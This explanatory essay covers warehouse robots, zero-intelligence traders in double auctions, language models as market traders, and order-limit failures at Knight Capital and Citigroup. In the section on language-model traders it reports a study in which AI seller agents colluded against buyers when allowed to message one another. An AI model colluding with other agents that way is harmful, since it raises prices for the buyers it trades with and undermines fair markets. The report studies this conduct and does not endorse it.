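1. A person takes items out of plastic boxes, checks them for damage, removes unsuitable ones such as liquids, and lays the rest on a conveyor with their shortest side upright. One person feeds three robots.
2. The conveyor takes each item to a wall of 32 slots beside a robot, where it waits for a suitable bin.
3. Cameras photograph the arriving pod. Neural networks trained to see through the bands estimate where the items are, and the software calculates how much room the robot could make in each bin.
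4. The software chooses an item, a bin and one of a fixed set of movements. A pod can have up to 52 bins, so there may be 1,664 pairs of items and bins to consider.
5. A foam disc turns the item to the right angle, a hook opens the bands, and the arm inserts the item. If necessary, it first pushes the bin's contents aside with a thin aluminum plank.

Much of this is a factory-style workcell. The item reaches the gripper at a known place and angle, and conveyor belts on the gripper's two paddles draw it in, so the arm doesn't have to pick it up. Because every movement starts from the same place and ends at the face of a pod, the engineers could calculate about 300,000 paths in advance. The robot needs skill mainly inside the bin, where nobody has arranged the items for it.

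The arm measures force as it works. If it can't make enough room, it usually keeps hold of the item and returns it to the wall of slots for another attempt. In that case, a wrong estimate of the space in a bin causes only a delay.

### Results of 100,000 attempts

The system had made more than 500,000 stows in a large warehouse by the time of the study. Hudson and colleagues analyzed the most recent 100,000 attempts, and human observers labeled each outcome. In an "unproductive" attempt, the robot safely kept the item. Defects include dropped items, damage, and problems such as an item sticking out of its bin.

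| Method | Attempts | Successful | Unproductive | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use space that is already free | about 79,800 | 90.7% | 5.7% | 3.6% |
| Push other items aside first | about 20,200 | 66.7% | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| All | 100,000 | 85.9% | 9.3% | 4.8% |

Pushing items aside accounted for a fifth of the attempts, 16% of the successful stows and 40% of the defects. Amazon could remove those defects by forbidding such pushes, but the robot would fill pods less densely and have to change them sooner. Each change takes about six seconds.

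In March 2025 the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people working on the same floor. People are still faster at rearranging a bin, but the robots save time by opening the bands while collecting the next item. In a separate trial at one workcell, a learned model that predicted which attempts would succeed raised the rate from about 308 to 326 an hour.

Dropped items were the most common defect, at 3.8% of attempts. At the March rate, each robot drops about ten items an hour, and a person has to deal with them. The largest cause, accounting for 19% of drops, was a failure to open the bands completely. A caught band can act like a slingshot and throw the item back out. The robot carried on even when it detected this problem, because 60% of such attempts still succeeded and took little extra time. That rule makes sense for maximizing speed but not if drops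 are expensive, and Hudson and colleagues said it would have to change as the system grew.

Soft and thin items also caused drops, because they transmit too little force for the arm to sense that something is wrong. One soft toy in a plastic bag bent over the edge of the bin and slid to the floor. Unproductive attempts often happened because the robot couldn't get its plank between an item and the wall of the bin, or because the contents didn't move as far as the software had predicted.

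The robot damaged items in only 0.24% of attempts. More than a quarter of this damage came from falls, and another 14% from inserting books, whose pages can catch on a neighboring item and fold back. The gripper also crushed some light boxes because it squeezed everything with the same force. A gentler grip for light items would probably fix that without improving the robot's judgment.

### What Vulcan leaves to people

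Amazon estimates that Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item the company stores, according to Chain Store Age, and the robot can signal a person to take over an item it can't move. This limits the range of items the robot handles, much as a constraint on the environment would.

From January to March 2025, the picking version succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to extract an item (90.9%), according to Zhong. Those attempts exclude the roughly 19.4% of requests that went to people because the software couldn't find a workable plan. If each remaining request led to one attempt, the robot filled about 73% of all requests. When the software rejects a request, a mobile robot may have to carry the whole pod to a human picker, which adds traffic to the floor.

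Hudson and colleagues suggest another way to divide stowing between robots and people. If robots filled only the top rows of each pod, people would no longer need stepladders, and their stowing rate would rise by an estimated 4.5%. The robots could then be useful without matching people at every bin.

Learning has also brought small improvements to Amazon's other arms. Zhong reports that a model trained on records of real attempts raised the success rate of Robin, an arm that lifts packages, from 92.28% to 93.73%, cutting failures by almost a fifth. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon's latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025, but Amazon had stopped using it in its operations by February 2026. Amazon still expects to more than double its number of arms in 2026 and to expand the use of Vulcan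 in 2027.

### Proteus outside the fence

In June 2022 Amazon announced Proteus, a mobile robot that could work among people instead of in a caged-off area (Mui, 2022). It lifts wheeled carts of packages and carries them towards the loading docks.

Proteus finds its position without floor stickers by comparing what its sensors detect with a map of its work area, a technique called *simultaneous localization and mapping*. It chooses its own path and stops quickly when a person, a cart or another robot comes too close. Stopping is nearly always safe for a slow vehicle on a flat floor, so Proteus doesn't need to be good at predicting what people will do.

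Proteus's surroundings still need upkeep. According to Amazon, "floor monitors" clear away spills and stray objects, and technicians clean the robot's cameras and sensors. The carts have a standard shape that lets Proteus drive under them, and the robot has the location of every charger. In June 2026 Amazon presented an upgraded version that takes instructions in plain language, according to *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (Dent, 2026).

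Amazon's mobile robots other than Proteus typically still follow stickers in fenced areas. This seems reasonable, because a storage area that people rarely need to enter gains little from robots that can avoid them, and it would lose the space saved by packing the pods closely. Near the docks, people and robots have to share the floor, so the ability to avoid people is worth having.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

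Homes have no floor markers and nobody to sort the items, and their layouts vary. To test whether a robot can handle homes, researchers have to try it in ones that were not in its training data.

*π0.5* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops general-purpose robot models, describes a vision-language-action model that controlled two types of mobile robot in three real homes absent from its training data. The robots had to put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. The company reports that they succeeded consistently on a variety of tasks in each home. The scores aren't directly comparable with Vulcan's success rates because they included credit for partly finished work, such as about 50% for moving half the dishes.

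The training data included about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework in roughly 100 other homes. In repeatable trials in mock rooms, this model did about as well as one that had also trained on data from the test rooms. For these tasks, varied training data could largely replace preparation for a particular place. Collecting data in 100 homes is expensive, but the developer does it only once, whereas Amazon has to lay a grid in every new warehouse.

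An older trial suggests that simplifying the room and the task can still help. In 2024, researchers from New York University and Meta tested OK-Robot, which combined existing vision and grasping models, in ten homes it hadn't been trained in. It succeeded 58.5% of the time at picking up an object and dropping it somewhere else. The rate rose to about 82% when the researchers tidied the rooms, improved the wording of the requests and left out objects that were too large, translucent or slippery. Because they made these changes together, the figures don't show how much the tidying contributed.

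Company demonstrations have gone further than these trials. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that a later model, π*0.6, had folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. That is good evidence that the robot can keep working at one task, but a single long run doesn't show how often it would fail across many homes. Home robots have probably become more reliable since then, as Xiaomi's factory robots did within a few months in 2026.

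## An auction experiment with traders that bid at random

One way to measure how much an environment contributes to good results is to fill it with agents that have no skill. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in a laboratory market with programs that picked prices at random. These programs wasted more than a tenth of the possible gains from trade. When the economists barred them from trading at a loss, the programs did about as well as people.

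### How a double auction works

In a double auction, buyers announce prices they would pay (bids) and sellers announce prices they would accept (asks). In the continuous version, which most large stock exchanges use in some form, traders can quote a price at any time, and a trade happens as soon as a bid is at least as high as an ask. They trade at the earlier of the two quotes, so if a seller asks for 7 and a buyer then bids 8, the price is 7.

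In the laboratory, the experimenter gives each buyer a private value, which is what a unit is worth to that buyer, and each seller a private cost. The buyer's profit is the value minus the price, and the seller's is the price minus the cost. The price cancels out when these are added, so the total gain from a trade is the value minus the cost. *Allocative efficiency* is the traders' total gain divided by the largest total gain possible. The *equilibrium price* is the price at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell.

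In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin had people meet at random and haggle, and they achieved only a fraction of the possible gains from trade. In 1962 Vernon Smith used a double auction instead, and prices quickly approached equilibrium even though each trader knew only their own values or costs. Smith's result showed that the rules mattered, but his traders were also trying to make money, which economists had generally thought was what made markets efficient.

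### The 1993 experiment

In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder recalls that the experiment grew out of a course on program trading he taught after the 1987 stock market crash. His students traded by hand, then wrote programs to trade for them, and asked him to enter one of his own. He and Gode wrote a strategy that was a single line of code.

Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each market had 12 traders, half of them buyers, and the experimenters ran five markets with different values and costs. A trader could trade several units but had to start with the most profitable one. Every trade cancelled all outstanding quotes. Business students had four minutes per trading period, and the programs had 30 seconds.

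| Traders | How they chose a price | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Business students | Their own judgment | about 99% |
| Constrained programs | At random, but never at a loss | about 99% |
| Unconstrained programs | At random from 1 to 200 | below 90% |

Neither type of program stored past events or used market information. The only difference was that a constrained buyer never bid above its value and a constrained seller never asked for less than its cost. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result. They found many, but none changed it.

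The ban also never blocked a sensible trade. The software had every trader's exact values and costs, and nobody could resell a unit, so taking a loss on one trade could never help a trader profit later. Real exchanges and brokers don't have this information, so their limits on orders have to be much cruder.

### A market with four traders

A small example shows why the ban is so effective. Two buyers value a good at 10 and 4, and two sellers have costs of 3 and 9. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 3, for a gain of 7. If everyone trades, the total gain is (10 + 4) − (3 + 9) = 2, whoever trades with whom. Given enough time, unconstrained random traders will all trade, so their efficiency falls to 2/7, or 29%.

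Suppose now that traders can't make losing trades. Prices can range from 0 to 13, and the market repeatedly picks a buyer and a seller at random and has each quote one price. The buyer who values the good at 10 picks a price at random between 0 and 10, and the seller whose cost is 3 picks one at random between 3 and 13. They trade only if both prices fall between 3 and 10 and the bid is the higher of the two. The first condition has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, and the second then holds half the time, so the chance of a trade is 24.5%.

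| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Total gain | Prices at which neither loses | Chance of a trade when they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 to 10 | 24.5% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 to 10 | 1.25% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 to 4 | 1.25% |
| 4 | 9 | −5 | none | 0 |

The ban prevents the pair at 4 and 9 from trading, and it leaves the pair at 10 and 9 such a narrow range of prices that they rarely agree. The best trade happens first with a probability of 24.5/27, or 90.7%, and the two remaining traders then can't trade. In the other 9.3% of cases, the wrong pair trades first, the remaining pair can still trade at a profit, and the total gain is only 2. The average gain is 6.54, an efficiency of 93%.

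So the ban makes the bad outcome unlikely but not impossible. Competition between the traders reduces the risk further. If all four quote at once and only the highest bid and the lowest ask can trade, the buyer at 4 has to outbid the buyer at 10 as well as meet the seller's price. The chance that the wrong pair trades first drops to 3.6%, and efficiency rises to 97%.

Competent traders would reach the same outcome without a ban. The buyer at 10 would refuse to pay more than 9 after seeing someone else ask for 5, and the buyer at 4 would drop out.

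### Which rules do the work

Even with a ban on losing trades, traders can miss most of the possible gains if the market pairs them badly. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives an example with five buyers who value a unit at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers with costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If they trade in that order, nobody loses, but each pair gains only 1, for a total of 5 out of a possible 15.

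In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, Gode and Sunder (1997) asked which market rules prevent the loss of gains from trade. Sunder later listed three ways to lose these gains: traders make losing trades, they fail to agree on profitable ones, or someone who shouldn't trade takes the place of someone who should.

Repeated bidding gives traders who fail to agree more chances to trade. In Sunder's simplest model, one buyer has a value of 1, one seller has a cost of 0, and both quote at random between 0 and 1. Their quotes cross half the time, so a single round gives an expected efficiency of 50%. Further rounds raise the lower bound on expected efficiency to 81%, and the remaining losses come from the wrong people trading.

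Giving priority to the best price limits those losses. With many surplus buyers and no price system, the wrong buyer almost always gets the unit, and efficiency can fall to zero. If traders must honor their quotes and the highest bid wins, expected efficiency is at least 75%. Letting sellers quote as well as buyers raises this minimum to 81%. Efficiency stays this high because a surplus buyer who bids nearly as high as the right one must also value the good nearly as much, so the more efficiency a mistake would lose, the less often it happens.

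In Gode and Sunder's 1993 experiment, every trade cancelled all outstanding quotes. They presented this rule as a simplification, but it greatly affects efficiency. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, simulated markets of 200 constrained random traders. Mean efficiency was 91.0% with the rule and 49.7% when quotes stayed in place until somebody accepted them. Cancelling the quotes makes traders pick new prices, whereas in the other version each trader quoted only once. Random traders do well largely because they can try again, much as a part that falls off a bowl feeder's track can climb it again. LiCalzi and colleagues also found that cancelling only some of the quotes, which is more practical for a real exchange, can work about as well.

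### Is the ban part of the market?

Gode and Sunder called the ban a budget constraint that the market imposes on its traders. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject this. An exchange can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has, but she may have far more money than the good is worth to her. To stop her from overpaying, the exchange would have to know what the good is worth to her, and she could lie about that. They conclude that the ban is really *individual rationality*, a trader's disposition to accept only trades that don't make her worse off. On this view, the experiment compared traders who have some rationality with traders who have none, and showed that rationality matters.

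Tubaro largely agrees but thinks the programs' rationality is still modest. They improve their position without trying to maximize profit. She also points to the rule that they must trade their most profitable unit first. Someone who buys water for drinking before water for a fountain has ranked their needs and acted on the ranking. The experimenters did this for the programs.

Sunder replies that the no-loss condition is so weak that it is "almost indistinguishable" from the constraints that markets impose. That fairly describes how little the programs do, but it doesn't address the point about information, because even a very simple rule can depend on a number that only the trader knows.

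The dispute partly depends on where the ban comes from. In the simulation, the experimenters' software could apply it to any trader, so it would remain in place if the traders were replaced and belongs to the environment. In an ordinary market, traders have to apply the ban themselves, so it is part of their competence. An intermediate case is a company that sets the highest price its trading program may pay. The company knows the value, so it can impose the ban from outside, but the protection depends on the company entering the right limit.

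### Prices and profits

High efficiency means that the right people traded. It leaves open what they paid, and here random traders do much worse than people.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Suppose there is one buyer with a value of 10 and two sellers with costs of 3. The sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to 3. But if random pairs meet as before, and either side is equally likely to have quoted first, the average price is 6.5. The market is still 100% efficient, since any trade gains 7, but the buyer makes half the profit she should have made under competition. In the four-trader market, the best pair also trades at 6.5 on average, which happens to be the middle of the equilibrium range of 4 to 9. Cliff and Bruten argue that Gode and Sunder's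 prices were close to equilibrium for a similar reason.

Prices also don't settle from one trading period to the next. Their range narrows within a period, because the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first and leave, but it widens again when the next period starts. Gjerstad and Shachat report a median standard deviation of 8.53 for prices in simulations with constrained random traders, compared with 1.70 for people who had already traded for several periods. The figure was 1.74 for a program that estimates from past quotes how likely each price is to be accepted and picks the most profitable one. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that *zero intelligence* also fails to reproduce some patterns of real financial markets, such as the clustering of large price movements.

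Cliff and Bruten's "zero-intelligence-plus" programs start with a random profit margin and adjust it after watching other traders. A seller raises its margin when a unit sells at or above its asking price, and lowers it when a rival undercuts that price. Each adjustment closes only part of the gap to a target price, so one odd trade has a limited effect. This very small amount of learning was enough to bring prices significantly closer to the human data than random bidding did.

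Experience can also make a constraint irrelevant. A price ceiling above the equilibrium price affects laboratory markets, although in theory it shouldn't. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, reproduced many of the effects with traders that bid at random and can't adapt to the ceiling. Ladley notes that the ceiling doesn't affect prices if the experimenter introduces it after human traders have found the equilibrium.

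Skill matters more to the individual trader than to the market. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, describes a 2001 experiment in which IBM researchers had people and programs trade in the same double auctions. The zero-intelligence-plus programs earned an average of 103% of their expected equilibrium profit, and the people earned 88%. Random traders' success against copies of themselves is therefore not evidence of how they would do against a skilled opponent.

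But more complicated programs don't always win. In a tournament with over 30 programs and $10,000 in prizes, the winner was a very simple "sniper". It waited until the best bid and ask were close or time was running out, then took the deal. It relied on others to do the bargaining, so it performed badly against copies of itself.

### Language models as traders

Language models can observe, remember and plan, so they are far more competent in general than programs that bid at random, but this hasn't reliably made double auctions more efficient. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's experiment with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all running the same model. They ran each market ten times, and each run had five rounds of up to 300 turns.

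| Model | Efficiency in round 1 | Efficiency in round 5 | Average over five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 91% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 72% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 67% | 53% |

The smallest model did best, and GPT-5.4 did much worse than its smaller version. The GPT-5.4 traders usually improved on the best quote by one cent and did not trade until the gap between bid and ask had almost closed. Many rounds ended before that happened. Like the sniper, they were waiting for a good price in a market where everyone else was doing the same. A longer round would probably have produced more trades, and the models had instructions to maximize profit but none on how to weigh it against the risk of not trading. The result is weak evidence that competence itself does harm, but it shows that a trader can avoid losses and still waste nearly half of the market's gains.

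Changing the rules can help such traders. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) tested four models from 2025 under five sets of rules, with the same values and costs throughout. In a call market, where every trader submits one sealed quote and the software then matches the best bids with the best asks, average efficiency was 88.6%. In a continuous double auction, where each trader had one turn per period and had to decide whether to accept a standing quote, it was 71.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 35.2% in the continuous auction to 100% in the call market. GPT-5 had less to gain, going from 89.1% to 98.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse in the call market, falling from 81.4% to 63.8%.

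The rules had an even larger effect on how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices and buyers could only accept or pass, but 14.3% when buyers posted the prices. The side that set the price evidently made its offers too generous, a mistake that doesn't show up in measures of efficiency.

Newer models can do very well when each trader quotes only one price, a setting in which random traders often fail to trade. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in auctions with three buyers and three sellers, who each quoted one price without seeing the others' quotes. When the models knew only how the traders ranked by value or cost, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains and Grok 4.7 achieved 97.4%. When the researchers revealed everyone's exact values and costs, these figures fell to 64.1%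 and 62.1%. The models used the information to demand better prices, and buyers then often offered less than sellers asked.

Programs that bid at random would have ignored the extra information. For models that can exploit it, withholding it is a useful simplification, at least in this auction. Hiding exact values isn't always best, though. In a different task, where two agents exchanged several resources, revealing exact values raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72% to 86%.

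Capable traders can also cooperate against the other side of the market. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a market in which every seller had a cost of $80 and every buyer a value of $100. Each trade created a gain of $20, and the price determined how the buyer and seller split it. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, and GPT-4.1 sellers compromised with buyers less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers did. Struski and colleagues caution that high prices alone don't prove collusion, since their models often failed to reach equilibrium anyway.

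Sellers may gain even without an agreement. In simulated electricity trading between households, *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) reports that sellers using a language model took a growing share of the gains. Buyers using the same model kept their bids high because they preferred a small profit to a failed trade. A ban on trading at a loss would not have protected them, because they still profited from each trade.

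## Order limits at brokers and exchanges: the Knight and Citigroup errors

Brokers and exchanges reject orders that are probably mistakes, based on the order's size and price, the usual trading volume in the stock and the money the customer has to spend. Traders still make the mistakes, but fewer of them reach the market. Unlike the software in Gode and Sunder's experiment, a real broker can't block every losing trade.

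### The checks and who must run them

An order typically passes through several programs on its way to an exchange. A trader or a trading program creates it, an algorithm may divide it into smaller orders, and a router sends those to one or more exchanges. A firm can place checks at each stage:

- A *maximum order size* caps the number of shares, and a *maximum order value* caps the amount of money. A cap of 100,000 shares allows a $1 million order in a $10 stock but a $50 million order in a $500 stock, so firms usually need both.
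- A *price collar* rejects orders too far from a reference price. With a collar of 5% around $100, nobody can bid more than $105 or offer to sell for less than $95.
- A *credit threshold* caps a customer's total exposure, and a *capital threshold* does the same for the broker's own trading.
- A *duplicate-order check* rejects orders that look like accidental repeats.
- A *message limit* caps how many orders a program can send in a given time.
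- A *kill switch* cancels a program's outstanding orders and stops it from sending new ones.

These checks affect only the orders of one firm or customer, whereas a trading halt stops everyone.

In the US, the duty to check orders falls on the broker. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", in November 2010. It requires brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system to block orders that exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold. They must also reject apparent duplicates and orders with an abnormal price or size, whether the problem appears in one order or builds up over a short period. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

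The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allows a broker to use an exchange's software for these checks, but the broker alone must control the settings, so a customer can't loosen a limit in the middle of the day. The rule applies equally to orders typed in by people and orders generated by computers.

The EU puts duties on both trading firms and exchanges. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade with algorithms to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. Its chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems* also requires price collars, message limits, and maximum order values and volumes for all financial instruments. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU. *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from the UK's markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority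 (FCA), requires exchanges to run their own price collars and limits on order value and volume, so an error has to get past two sets of limits.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Its router took each customer's order, known as the *parent order*, and sent one or more smaller *child orders* to exchanges until it had filled the parent. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a program for retail investors' orders on August 1, 2012, and Knight wrote new router code to take part.

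The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new code, the programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

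Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. Because Power Peg no longer had a working counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost over $460 million.

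Knight had several checks against erroneous orders, but most were applied before orders reached the router. The 212 parent orders correctly passed these checks because they were genuine customer orders. The fault arose after that point, and Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders that left the router with those that had entered it. The router did apply a price cap, but not to orders received before the market opened, which included these 212.

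Knight also had a $2 million limit on total exposure in the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but it hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. Senior staff could see the account growing, but the monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy.

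Knight had an earlier chance to prevent the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Once the trouble began, staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect the router, so they looked for the fault while it kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too, although going back to the previous version is often a sensible response to a bad release.

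Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under the market access rule.

### Many small orders that each pass

Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so no plausible limit on the size of a single order would have stopped them. A firm can catch this kind of error only by adding orders together.

A running total of a customer's shares has to include outstanding orders as well as completed trades. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends child orders for 100 shares each. If ten child orders are waiting at exchanges and the total counts only completed trades, the total is still zero, and the router may send ten more. If all twenty trade, the customer has 2,000 shares. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but those limits didn't count outstanding orders.

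The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms in the UK, describes a similar problem at Citigroup's London trading company in May 2021. A Citigroup router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second in one stock, and had generated 1,066,493 by the time staff stopped it. Four months earlier, the business had asked its technology team to switch off some of the router's checks because another system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the duplicate-order check and the checks on volume and price. The exchange noticed the orders first, because the disabled duplicate-order check couldn't raise an alarm at Citigroup.

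A check at the start of the chain can't catch errors that begin later, as Knight had already found. This is a reason to keep later checks that seem duplicated, even though each one adds some delay and upkeep. EU supervisors now expect firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders, and to check that the child orders don't add up to more than the parent.

### Citigroup, May 2022

A year later, the same Citigroup company had a much larger accident. On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a first hedge for a client's trade. The order form had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the units box. One unit cost about $7,684, so the form created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

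The trader checked the size before going on, but looked at a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was unavailable that morning, so the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the true value.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
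| Trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended them after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. On average, it sold $58 million, the entire amount intended, about every 35 seconds. The selected algorithm was designed to spread the orders over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to notice the error. Citigroup would have sold far more if the trader had chosen to trade immediately. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

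The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Both amounts include a 30% discount because Citigroup agreed to settle. The Prudential Regulation Authority's fine covered four years of weak controls, including the 2021 incident.

### Hard limits compared with warnings

Citigroup's order system had both hard limits and warnings, so the accident allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. The hard limits stopped $248 billion of orders, while the warnings didn't stop any.

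The system listed 711 messages in one pop-up window. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 that reported hard limits, so the other 646 were warnings. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss every warning with one click on "Override soft warnings". The most useful warning, for baskets worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing price data, it didn't give the basket's value and instead read "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" (*wave notional* is Citigroup's term for the total value of a basket).

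The length of the list can't be the whole explanation, though, because the trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that correctly showed the remaining total as about $196 billion.

Habit probably played a part. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk had closed a pop-up with a correct warning that the system would apply price limits to some orders. The trader hadn't wanted those limits, but said the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and prices. People learn to dismiss warnings that are usually harmless. A trader who sees 20 warnings a day, of which one in 10,000 concerns a serious error, will meet such an error about once in 500 working days.

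The EU's guidance recommends that traders re-enter some information, not just click, before they can override a warning. Which information they re-enter matters, because Citigroup's trader would probably have typed 58 million units again if asked for the quantity. If the system had asked for the total value in dollars, it could have compared the trader's answer with the order's actual value and detected that they differed by a factor of more than 7,000.

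The hard limits also had a serious gap, because they capped each order at $2 billion and 200 million shares but didn't cap the basket. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million each, so this was another case in which each order passed even though the total was absurd. In theory, 349 orders just under the value limit could add up to almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on whole baskets since 2013, but the company never extended it to London. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled every order.

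When 58 orders in one basket each exceed a hard limit on value or number of shares, the whole basket is almost certainly wrong, but the software cancelled only those 58 orders and let the rest through. A rule that held the entire basket after any breach would have prevented the sales. It would also delay a legitimate basket with a single oversized order, but that delay seems worth accepting.

Warnings are still useful for orders that are large but plausible, where a hard limit would block too many legitimate orders. A firm can set a warning at a lower level and a hard limit at a higher one, as Citigroup's London desk did for single orders. Its warning was set at $50 million and its hard limit at $2 billion, but it had only the warning for baskets.

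### Setting the limit

The US rule doesn't specify amounts. SEC staff expect a broker to consider the customer's business, finances and trading patterns when choosing a threshold, and to be able to justify its choice. The broker must keep checking that the threshold still fits.

A loose limit catches only very large errors. After the accident, Citigroup lowered its limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million and gave London a basket limit of $4 billion. The new limits would have stopped the $444 billion basket. But $4 billion is about 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell, so a $580 million basket, the result of typing one extra zero, would only have triggered a warning.

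A tight limit blocks legitimate orders, and working around it can cause new errors. In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company from another bank to Citigroup, which required Citigroup to buy and sell that number of shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part, for 2 million shares with no price limit, into the closing auction. They noticed the rejected sale only after the auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

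The exchange's limit worked as intended, and the loss came from how Citigroup handled a false refusal. Citigroup later programmed its trading system to check each exchange's limit before sending orders, which keeps the limit in place but removes the hurried manual work.

A limit can fit better if it is set as a percentage of the stock's daily trading volume. A $50 million order is 1% of a day's trading in a stock with a daily volume of $5 billion, but 250% in one with a daily volume of $20 million. Citigroup already had a hard limit of 95% of average daily volume for orders that went straight to an exchange, but not for orders that went through its algorithms. The FCA found that this limit, too, would have cancelled the whole basket, and Citigroup extended it to algorithmic orders within two weeks. The limit can also block legitimate orders. It would presumably have blocked the client's order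 in 2018, which was 1.5 times the stock's average daily volume.

A suitable limit can also become unsuitable. Citigroup's trading system suspended orders in a stock once its price had moved a certain percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, staff raised this threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it again until after the accident more than two years later. The threshold suspended only eight orders during the accident, and returning it to 5% beforehand would have reduced the sales.

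People may also change limits too freely. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at Citigroup made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that quotes prices to clients, without the approval that company policy required. They didn't know they needed it. A limit that traders can adjust themselves is closer to a warning than to a hard limit. Under the EU's guidance, risk and compliance staff should therefore be involved in any change, and firms should prevent traders from avoiding a hard limit by splitting a blocked order.

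### What better testing and training would have prevented

The argument for improving competence is strong in Knight's case because the fixes would have taken little effort. The SEC considered that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole incident. Retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed that its counter no longer worked, and deleting it in 2003 would have left no Power Peg code to run. Sending a small test order through each of the eight servers would probably have exposed the missing code as well.

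These measures would also have served customers better than a limit, because correct code would have filled their orders. A cap on exposure would have stopped the router within moments and saved most of the $460 million, but Knight would still have had a broken router and customers waiting for their trades.

This approach depends on somebody thinking of the right test. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks kept using test data when real trading began. Knight corrected that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from any system. A limit on total exposure works whichever program fails, if someone has connected it.

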